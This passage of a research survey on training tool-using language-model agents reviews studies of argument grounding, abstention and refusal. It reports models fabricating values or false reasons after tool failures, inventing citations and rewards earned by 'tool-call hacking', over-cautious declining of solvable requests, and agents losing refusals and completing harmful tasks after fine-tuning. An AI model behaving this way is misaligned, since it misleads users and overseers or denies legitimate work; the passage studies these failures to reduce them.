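Some of RL's benefit in these experiments may come from the reasoning it encourages. When Zhang and colleagues stopped requiring the model to reason before the call, the RL score fell from 84.8 to 81.9. Those runs used a larger mixture of training data than the matched comparison, yet 81.9 is barely above the 81.5 that SFT reached when trained on the calls alone.

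The two papers disagree about how to score an attempt. Qian and colleagues give partial credit for the tool's name, the argument names and each value. Suppose the model calls `refund` with the right order number and the wrong amount. It earns one point for the tool, one for the argument names and one of two for the values, or 3 out of 4. Their formula turns this into

$$6 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$$

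on a scale from −3 to 3. Zhang and colleagues give 1 for a call that is right in every respect and 0 for anything else, so this refund would earn nothing. Each group found that its own scheme worked better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, partial credit for the format and the function name lowered the average from 84.8 to 82.6, which they attribute to models collecting points for superficial matches. Chauhan and colleagues' results on arguments in the wrong language favoured finer scoring, so the best choice probably depends on which part of the call the model tends to get wrong.

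The two papers' SFT results also differ by 41 points, far more than SFT and RL differ in either paper. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 86.4 on BFCL's non-live calls after SFT on the calls alone, while Qian and colleagues' scored 45.2. The two SFT runs used different data, prompts and training settings.

Neither paper tests choice by description as defined above, because BFCL's function names usually fit what the functions do. This often makes the choice easy. On the non-live questions that offer several functions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.5 without this training, and Zhang and colleagues' RL model scored 95.0. On the corresponding live questions, which users contributed, RL raised the score from 74.9 to 80.4. The scores also depend on correct arguments, so this gain may not come from choosing better tools.

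## Grounding of arguments and answers

After picking the right tool, a model still has to fill in the tool's arguments and then tell the customer what the results show. An argument is grounded if its value follows from what the model has in its context at that moment: the customer's messages, the schemas and earlier tool results. The model can copy the value or work it out by simple reasoning. If the shop refunds half the kettle's price of 39 euros, 19.50 euros is a grounded amount even though that number appears nowhere in the conversation. An answer is grounded if the context, usually the tool results, supports every factual claim in it.

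Grounding is different from correctness. Suppose a customer complains about a cracked kettle without giving an order number, and the assistant calls `get_order` with 4417, which happens to be the right order. The call is correct but ungrounded, and with the next customer the same habit will bring up a stranger's order. An answer can also be grounded but wrong, for example if the assistant reports a price of 93 euros from a database where a clerk mistyped it.

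Training can reinforce lucky guesses because filters and rewards are usually based on outcomes. A checker that inspects the shop's database afterwards finds one correct refund and passes the trajectory. Filtered SFT then trains the model to imitate the guess, and outcome-only RL rewards it.

### How demonstrations teach invention

Synthetic data can have the same hidden-information problem as the human agents with a second screen. Developers often have one language model play the customer from a written scenario while another plays the assistant. Suppose the scenario mentions order 4417 and a design mistake lets the assistant model read the scenario. The assistant may then call `get_order` with 4417 before the customer has given any number. The call succeeds, so the trajectory passes the outcome check. SFT then raises the probability of an order number in a context that contains none, and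 the student learns to make up a plausible one.

Training without the usual mask on tool results also teaches a model to invent records.

Demonstrations can also contain facts that are new to the model. After looking up the order, a teacher might add from memory that this kettle has a two-year guarantee. Nothing in the context supports the claim, and a small student may not know it. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) showed that learning unfamiliar facts through SFT makes a model more likely to miss questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Accuracy on other questions it could answer beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new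 facts out, accuracy ended at 96%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an early snapshot of the model cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues' best explanation is interference between similar names. They taught the model which countries a set of made-up places belonged to. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), learning a million new facts lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points. When the names were random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points. They consider this hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account like Schulman's, in which SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. But the two accounts can both be true, because all their test questions were ones the model had once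 been able to answer, and Schulman was worried about those it can't answer.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge. To estimate which claims in a set of training answers Qwen3-4B already knew, they asked the base model several differently worded questions about each claim. They then built three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts, and varied only the share of known claims in the answers. After training a model on each set, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

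| Factual claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Share of claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All known to the model | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half known | 13 | 39.5% |
| All unknown | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the refusals had a large effect only when the other examples never required the model to assert something it didn't know. When other examples did require this, the refusals no longer followed a rule the model could learn. The comparison covers one base model, and the answers with unknown claims were also somewhat shorter.

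### When a tool returns nothing usable

Fabrication is easiest to measure when a tool fails, because any specific value in the answer is then unsupported. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) measured it with 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional internal system. The questions asked for details such as the balance of one account or the stock of one product. The model had to call its only tool, which returned the same unusable result every time. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

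Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, classified the responses. An honest report discloses that the lookup failed. A fabrication states a value without a warning, whether the tested model made it up or passed on garbage such as "#Zx!!" as the balance. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a policy against sharing balances. The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The main results cover only the 688 questions for which the tool's description included the requested value, because on the others a refusal that blamed the tool's limits would have been true.

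When the prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. All but one of these were fabrications. The table shows the percentage for each type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| A corrupted value | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
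| Outdated or expired data | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| No data | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| A server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The model almost always reported a failure honestly when the status field was "error". The overall fabrication rate is an average over eight equally common types of failure, so it depends heavily on how common each type is. The rate is 18.8% over the six types with status "ok", but the model would almost never fabricate for a shop whose database fails only by timing out. Results also varied between domains, and the 95% interval for the overall rate is 8% to 21%.

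The fabrication rate was 10.2% without the instruction to rely on the tool and 12.1% with a stronger version of it. In three other models, adding the instruction raised fabrication by 6 to 17 points. Sethi and colleagues tested the prompts that ship with three agent frameworks and found rates of 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, although the LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler procedure and a different set of items. They audited nine frameworks in all and found that none includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

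The most effective remedy was an added instruction that let the model report failure instead of answering. The model had to begin with a status line, `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and choose the second whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This lowered the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%, or to 4.5% when this replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. With the frameworks' own prompts, the status line removed a smaller share of dishonest answers. With CrewAI's, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on domains not used to choose the remedy.

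Software can also read the status line. When the model declared a failure, more than 99% of its responses were honest, and when it left the line out, nearly half were fabrications. But every question in the benchmark had an unusable result, so these figures don't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a usable one. Also, only one person labelled responses to check the classifier, and only 30 of them.

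Sethi and colleagues trained no models, but their result suggests a gap in the demonstrations, because a model that reports failures correctly once the prompt offers that option already has the ability. In the OpenAgent study from the previous section, supervised examples of permanently failing tools taught the model to refuse impossible tasks, which supports this reading. For a capable model, the most useful demonstrations to add are probably ones in which a tool result looks successful but contains nothing usable.

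### Removing unsupported claims from the demonstrations

Developers can also check the arguments in demonstrations before training on them. Identifiers such as order numbers should appear earlier in the conversation, so a text search catches most invented ones. A derived value, such as half the price, needs a judge that can follow the reasoning. The check must use only the information the assistant had at that step. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, warn that critics of multi-turn tool use can end up relying on information the assistant didn't have, such as later tool results or the user's true intent.

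Saeidi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of language-model agents then labelled every action for unsupported content, breaches of the shop's rules and wrong tools. The researchers trained a critic on these labels. The labelling agents could consult the correct solution, but the critic was given only the conversation so far. In new attempts, the critic reviewed each action before it took effect, and the assistant revised any action the critic rejected. The successful attempts were then used for SFT.

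Compared with SFT on successful attempts without a critic, this raised the share of retail tasks solved in all four attempts from 12.2% to 16.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 12.2% to 14.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 114 test tasks, those gains are about five and three tasks, respectively. Results in three other domains were mixed. The scores measure task success, and the critic also screened for other faults, so they are weak evidence of how much removing invented arguments contributed.

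Becker and colleagues tested a filter called Recall Rewrite, which removes from each training answer the claims that the base model can't recall consistently. A stronger model then rewrites the remainder. In the biography test, 56.2% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. But the model also declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, so much of the improvement came from saying less. A model with a search tool has the better option of looking up what it doesn't know.

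Filtering is simpler when the facts are supposed to come from a tool, because the developer can compare each claim with the tool's result in the context. Becker and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thulke and colleagues, who made a model more faithful to retrieved text by removing unfaithful examples from its training data. *ToolHACE* (2026) provides tool-calling traces with the invented passages marked, which developers can use to train detectors for this filtering.

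### What preference pairs and support rewards add

A preference pair can single out one unsupported claim. Both responses might report a kettle's price from an order record, but only the rejected one adds a guarantee that the record doesn't mention. SFT on the preferred response lowers the probability of the guarantee only indirectly.

Published figures for preference training on tool results are scarce. The closest in this section are from the biography test, which involves no tools. Becker and colleagues tested the checkpoints that OLMo 3 7B's developers released after each training stage, and found that 30.7% of claims were supported after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL. Unlike Recall Rewrite, DPO also increased the number of supported claims, from 4,638 to 5,230. But on a test with a wider range of subjects, the supported share hardly changed over the three stages (77.9%, 76.6%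 and 78.5%), and SFT with Recall Rewrite on the same base model reached 82.7%. The stages also used different data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the preference loss.

RL on correct answers alone can make grounding worse. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that describe a person or thing through a chain of clues. A language model splits each question into single statements. A statement counts if the agent's answer names everyone and everything involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. Let $\hat r$ be the share of statements that count, divided by the best share in the group of attempts, and let $R_o$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

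$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat r, \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

A correct answer scores 1 if it has the best support in its group and 0.7 if it has no support. A wrong answer scores 0, regardless of its citations. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter model. The questions in the second column contained 10.1 statements on average. BrowseComp is a test of hard web searches.

| Training | Supported statements per question | BrowseComp accuracy, 64k-token limit | BrowseComp accuracy, 128k-token limit |
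|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| SFT, then RL on correct answers | 5.3 | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| SFT, then RL with the support reward | 6.6 | 17.9% | 24.8% |

RL that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy at 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training, but the agent supported fewer of its statements than after SFT. Zhang and colleagues found that it often worked from the last few clues and left the others unchecked. The support reward more than reversed the drop in supported statements, but the agent supported only 0.4 more statements than after SFT. The count of supported statements relies on the same kind of check as the reward, so the accuracy figures are more independent evidence.

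Results depended heavily on the details of the reward. Without the requirement that statements connect to the answer, agents earned credit for facts about unrelated people and things, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp fell from 24.7% to 20.8%. When agents could also earn the support reward for wrong answers, the score fell to 14.0%, below the 16.6% it had after SFT.

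The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) includes a check that the cited identifiers exist, and a judge grades the support for each claim as full, partial or absent. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deducts points for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise cite every document it retrieved.

### Citing without using the evidence

A checker that only counts citations would reward fabricated ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to base models and their post-trained versions. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. A preference model that saw only surface features of the citations chose the post-trained output 86% of the time, because it contained more citations. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the study doesn't prove that a reward caused the fabrication, and notes that ordinary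 instruction-following could explain the results.

Checking that a cited page supports a claim doesn't show that the model used the page. The model may have answered from memory and then attached a passage that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by editing the evidence. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. The researchers then appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in its context.

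This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same model, using RL on correct answers. These agents did no better, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points. The agents' rewards didn't depend on citations, so the result shows that training for accuracy doesn't automatically teach a model to cite the right source, but not that a citation reward would fail. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that the model cites the edited passage because the words do appear there.

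Training can reward an agent for relying on its tool results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for earning reward by making valid calls and answering correctly with reasoning that doesn't depend on the results. The paper's agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and cite those it relies on. During training, software replaces cited passages with unrelated text and compares the probability that the agent says "helpful" before and after. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, this part of the reward is 0.7. If it stays at 0.9, this part is zero. Other parts check that the citations are valid and that the cited evidence supports the answer.

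The full method answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, two tests that require combining several facts. SFT alone, on demonstrations from GPT-5, reached 45.5% and 41.9%. These scores don't measure grounding. Ma and colleagues describe a filter for the demonstrations that checked their structure and length, but not whether the evidence supported the answers. The altered-evidence reward tests the statement about helpfulness, so a model could learn to make that statement depend on the evidence and still answer from memory.

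In the shop example, a developer can test whether the answer depends on the `get_order` result by changing the price in it from 39 to 42 euros and checking that the refund and the message to the customer change too. The model has no other source for the price of order 4417, so a correct amount is usually good evidence that it used the result. The risk of citing a result without using it is mainly with public facts, which the model may have learned in training.

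## Abstaining, asking and admitting that no tool fits

A grounded call needs a suitable tool and a value for every required argument, but sometimes one of these is missing. If a customer wants a refund but gives no order number, the shop's assistant should ask for it. The assistant should admit that it can't book a repair if it has no tool for repairs. Researchers call both responses abstention, but they also use the word for some others that need different training.

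### What decides whether to abstain

In these two examples, the context determines the right response, so it is the same for every model. The schema for `refund` marks `order_id` as required, and the conversation contains no order number.

Other cases depend on what the model has learned. If a customer asks about the kettle's voltage and the assistant has no search tool, it should say it doesn't know unless it has reliably learned the answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) calls this epistemic abstention and separates it from prescriptive refusal, where a policy rules out a response that the model could have given. For example, an assistant should decline to help a customer claim refunds on strangers' orders, even if it has all the tools and information it needs.

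Imitation should work when the context shows whether to call a tool, ask or abstain. The information premise holds if the demonstrator saw only what the model sees, with no order number on a second screen. The coverage premise often fails. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that only one public training set for tool calling, from Glaive AI, included requests with missing information or no suitable tool. If tools appear in training prompts only when the demonstration ends in a call, a model can reach a low loss by calling a tool whenever it has one. Developers can add the missing examples, which should remove most of the failure, as supervised refusals did in the OpenAgent study.

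Many requests are slightly ambiguous, and an assistant that asks about every ambiguity is tiresome to use. It therefore has to weigh the risk of a wrong tool call against the annoyance of a needless question, but demonstrations don't show how much worse the wrong call is.

### The When2Call experiment

When2Call provides a test and training data for these cases. Each test question comes with four candidate responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't help, and a direct answer. All the questions require live data, a database or a specialised tool, so the direct answer is always made up.

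Ross and colleagues started from the questions users had contributed to BFCL. To make a question with missing information, they had another model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrite an original without one required argument. To make one that no tool could answer, they had Mixtral write a question close to the tool's subject but beyond what the tool can do, such as a request for students' grades when the tool returns only their records. In BFCL's own questions of this type, the tools are often unrelated to the request, which makes the mismatch easier to notice. For 258 of the 3,652 test questions, the prompt lists no tools. Ross and colleagues count the response with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length, as the model's choice.

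Models from 2024 did badly on this test. Of the 1,295 questions that no tool could answer, Llama 3.1 70B chose the tool call for 1,030 and admitted that it couldn't help for only 50. Qwen2.5-72B made fewer unwanted calls, but for 599 of the same questions it asked the user for more information, which wouldn't have helped.

Ross and colleagues then trained two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The first, the baseline, was SFT on a mixture of existing tool-calling data. The second added the When2Call examples to that mixture. The third continued training the baseline model with reward-aware preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, using the right response as the preferred one and a randomly chosen wrong response as the rejected one. All figures in the table are percentages.

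| Model and training | Calls when no tools exist | When2Call accuracy | BFCL, ordinary live calls | BFCL, no suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline SFT | 16 | 47.8 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 4.3 | 67.8 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preference training | 1.9 | 69.1 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, baseline SFT | 19 | 49.1 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 7.0 | 68.2 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
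| 8B, preference training | 1.2 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

SFT achieved most of the improvement on When2Call itself. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 19 points, compared with 21 for preference training. It also cut calls to nonexistent tools from 19% (about 49 questions) to 7.0% (18 questions), while preference training cut them to 1.2% (three questions). Preference training had a clearer advantage on ordinary calls. Adding the examples through SFT lowered the larger model's accuracy on these calls from 62.2% to 57.5%, whereas preference training kept it about the same, at 62.5%. The smaller model lost accuracy on ordinary calls with either method.

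Ross and colleagues credit the preference method for this, but the data differed as well as the loss. The 6,000 SFT examples were divided equally among calls, questions and admissions. The preference set had 4,500 examples in which a call was right and 3,000 of each other type, a mix meant to prevent excessive caution. Its final version also combined these pairs, one to one, with pairs that contrasted a correct call with one whose arguments were missing or wrong. The added pairs could by themselves explain why ordinary calls held up. Preference training also came after a complete round of SFT, while the SFT examples were part of that round. The study lacks a control that applies SFT to the preferred responses from the preference set at the same stage as preference training.

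The detailed results for the 8-billion-parameter model complicate the picture further. The table counts the questions on which each version chose the right response.

| Right response | Questions | Baseline SFT | SFT with When2Call | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool | 1,295 | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Ask for the missing argument | 1,062 | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Admit that no tool fits | 1,295 | 218 | 520 | 850 |

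On When2Call, preference training gave better results than SFT on the same kind of examples only for admitting that no tool fits. The preference-trained model was worse at asking for a missing argument and at calling a suitable tool. It wrongly declined 138 questions that a tool could answer, compared with 9 for the SFT model. It did better on BFCL's ordinary calls, possibly because BFCL checks the arguments a model writes and the preference data included practice with arguments. When2Call checks only whether the model prefers a ready-made call to the other responses.

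The scoring method also affects the results. For 300 of the questions, Ross and colleagues let the models write their own responses and had GPT-4 Turbo classify them. The larger model's F1 was then 57.1 after SFT and 66.1 after preference training, a wider gap than in the multiple-choice version. They recommend classifying written responses for models trained on When2Call, because such models have seen the typical phrasing of its candidate responses. In a manual check of 50 test questions meant to be unanswerable, 9 were flawed, three of them because a model could partly answer without a tool.

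### How examples of abstention make a model too cautious

The loss in ordinary calls has a simple statistical explanation. SFT fits the probability of each response in the training mixture. For a request $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of calling a tool as

$$\frac{P(\text{call} \mid x)}{P(\text{no call} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{call})}{P(x \mid \text{no call})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{call})}{P(\text{no call})}.$$

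The first factor on the right measures how well the request distinguishes the two cases. The second is the ratio of calls to other responses in the training data, which the developer sets.

Suppose a customer writes "same problem as last time, please refund it". The model estimates that such a message is four times as likely among requests that need a question as among requests that are ready for a call, so the first factor is 1/4. If 95% of the training examples are calls, the odds of a call are 19/4, which is a probability of 83%. If the developer adds examples without calls until there are two calls for every other response, the odds fall to 1/2 and the probability to 33%. The model is no better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, so it makes fewer correct calls as well as fewer wrong ones. For a request that is a thousand times as likely in the no-call case, the same change only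 lowers the probability of a call from about 2% to 0.2%.

The mix of training examples therefore implicitly affects how readily the model abstains. Ross and colleagues found that two calls for every abstention gave the best overall results with SFT, but this was also the ratio that lowered performance on ordinary calls by 4.7 and 6.2 points. They also tried an easy way to produce examples in which no tool fits, pairing tool descriptions at random with unrelated questions, but the model then called tools too rarely. The refusal templates in Kovalenko and Redchych's unfiltered data caused an extreme version of the same problem.

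Better examples can also improve the first factor. The most useful ones are probably close pairs, such as the same refund request with and without an order number, because only the missing number distinguishes them. When2Call's questions with missing arguments have this structure. The SFT version correctly asked for missing information in 464 more cases and lost 118 correct calls. For that loss, the gain is far larger than a shift towards caution would usually produce if the model had learned nothing about the requests.

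A preference pair can also penalise excessive caution directly, by using a rejected response that refuses a request a tool can satisfy. When2Call's preference data included such pairs, but the trained model still declined 138 such requests, so including both kinds of pair doesn't guarantee the right balance between them.

### A limit for every example

A July 2026 study used the same preference data to train smaller models with a different objective. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, start from the observation that a low average loss can hide complete failure on a minority of examples. Instead of a penalty on the average, they set a limit for each example. Training keeps the model close to a reference model while requiring, for every example $i$,

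$$\frac{1}{|y_i^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i) \ge -2, \qquad \frac{1}{|y_i^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i) \le -20.$$

The right response $y_i^+$ must have an average log-probability per token of at least −2, and the wrong response $y_i^-$ at most −20. Each example's weight in the loss grows for as long as the example violates its limit. A relaxed version lets the hardest examples miss their limits, with a penalty.

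The table shows F1 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) combines a preference loss with the SFT loss on the preferred response.

| Training | Call | Ask | Admit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this data | 57.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 24.7 |
| DPO | 75.4 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| CPO | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Limit on the average | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
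| Limit on each example | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 |

Limits on each example gave the most even results. A limit on the average gave the best score for admitting that no tool fits, but the worst score for asking among the trained models, and that asking score varied greatly between runs. When2Call's own preference-trained model similarly got better at declining and worse at asking questions. On Llama, CPO had the best average. On xLAM-2, another 1-billion-parameter model, limits on each example scored higher than CPO (83.5 compared with 78.7), although Hounie and colleagues had tuned the settings only for Llama.

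These scores use a more generous scale than the F1 that Ross and colleagues published. Their F1 average includes a fourth category, answering directly, in which their models score zero because a direct answer is never right. Without that category, their best 8-billion-parameter model scores 69.8, so even DPO on a model an eighth of the size did better on this test. That suggests a model doesn't need to be large to distinguish between calling, asking and declining. Hounie and colleagues' results also show that the choice of preference loss matters. But they didn't include plain SFT, so it's unclear whether any of these losses beats imitation on equal data, and they didn't test ordinary calls on BFCL.

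### NVIDIA's small DPO experiment

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report for an open model with about 30 billion parameters, describes a narrower test. Any attempt to call a tool when the system message declares none counts as a tool hallucination. The context alone is enough to tell that the call is wrong, and a program can detect it.

NVIDIA's researchers took 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and had the model write 32 solutions to each, so the preference pairs were on-policy. Some prompts offered tools and others didn't. Preferences depended on whether the answer was correct, and in one part of the data, a response that called an undeclared tool was always the rejected one. Training ran for 50 steps of 128 pairs each, so it used at most 6,400 of the roughly 50,000 pairs.

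On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rate of hallucinated calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero, and accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. These results show that a model can become more reliable about missing tools without becoming less capable. The drop in hallucinated calls may not have caused the rise in accuracy, because the pairs also rewarded correct answers.

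NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because RL had "already achieved comparable performance", but the report gives no figures for that comparison. It also gives no results for another round of SFT on the model's correct, tool-free solutions. That round would have used the same attempts and checks as DPO, so comparing the two would have shown whether the rejected responses were needed.

### When RL for reasoning makes matters worse

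Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that RL had the opposite effect. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools. In one, the user asks for a tool by name but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the user describes a task and the prompt provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the one provided.

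The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tool-use tasks, using ReCall, an existing recipe in which the model reasons before it acts. They also trained a version without the reasoning step, with the same data, reward function and settings. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning model, DPO and an instruction to use only the tools provided in the prompt.

| Model | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
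|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

RL with reasoning doubled the reward on solvable tasks but nearly eliminated the model's ability to abstain. Standard tests would not have shown this loss, since the model's score on part of BFCL's multi-turn group rose from 13.6 to 23.5 and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. RL on school mathematics, with no tools in training, also raised both hallucination rates.

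Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more closely associated with the effect on hallucination than RL in general is. The comparison only partly supports this, because the run without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the run with reasoning, so hallucination may depend on how much training changed the model. Comparing checkpoints with equal rewards would help separate the two explanations.

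Reasoning models trained by imitation show the problem too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs through SFT, hallucinated in 74.3% of cases without tools, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek started from a mathematics model, not the Instruct model. Switching on a single model's "thinking" mode is a cleaner test, and it had a smaller and uneven effect. Without tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B.

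Ravikumar's explanation is that training that rewards only correct results never rewards declining. In GRPO, an attempt that declines a solvable refund task gets the same negative advantage as one that refunds the wrong customer. Training therefore makes declining less likely, which is right for that task but can carry over to impossible ones. Adding impossible tasks without changing the reward would not help, since every attempt would score zero. The reward can't fully explain Yin and colleagues' results, because their run without reasoning used the same reward and changed much less.

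It does suggest a remedy that they didn't test. When the context makes clear whether a task can be solved with the available tools, the developer can remove a needed tool from a solvable task and give a reward of 1 for saying that the remaining tools can't solve it. The reward can then favor justified refusals over lazy ones instead of discouraging both.

In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was an honest admission when the tool was missing and a correct call, rather than an evasive refusal, when it was present. Training on these pairs undid about 60% of the rise in hallucination, but also about half of the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable under current methods, but they tried only one DPO dataset on one badly affected model. NVIDIA's researchers reduced hallucinated calls and raised accuracy at the same time, starting from a model with a much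 milder problem and using pairs that also rewarded correct answers. Preference training reduced hallucination in both experiments, but the loss of usefulness seems to depend on the starting model and the pairs.

### When the answer depends on what the model knows

Rewards for epistemic abstention are harder to design, because the developer can't tell from the request alone whether the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and declining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering when

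$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose a right answer about the kettle's voltage scores one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. The assistant should then answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If wrong answers also scored zero, it should always guess. Ravikumar points out that several popular benchmarks treat wrong answers this way. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a random guess scores 0.25 on average and declining scores zero. Developers who use such a scoring rule as the reward in RL train the model to guess.

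*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers explicitly train reasoning models. According to Ravikumar, that average covers only two pairs of models, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The benchmark also mixes questions where the context determines whether to abstain with questions where that depends on what the model knows.

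*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models answer an unsolvable one. If so, training needs to teach the model to decline problems it already represents as unsolvable, which is a smaller task than teaching it to recognize them. For gaps in factual knowledge, SFT still needs model-specific targets, as Becker and colleagues' biography experiment showed.

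### Refusals of harmful requests

Ordinary demonstrations can also remove a kind of abstention a model already had. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but agent training datasets usually contain only legitimate tasks carried out to the end. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured the result by fine-tuning models on harmless web navigation and coding tasks, then giving them harmful ones. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

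| Model | Web, refused | Web, harmful task completed | Code, refused | Code, harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 → 7.9 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 43.4 → 66.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.2 → 4.8 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 63.3 → 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 → 12.7 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 40.1 → 37.0 | 30.1 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 19.9 → 3.2 | 50.2 → 77.8 |

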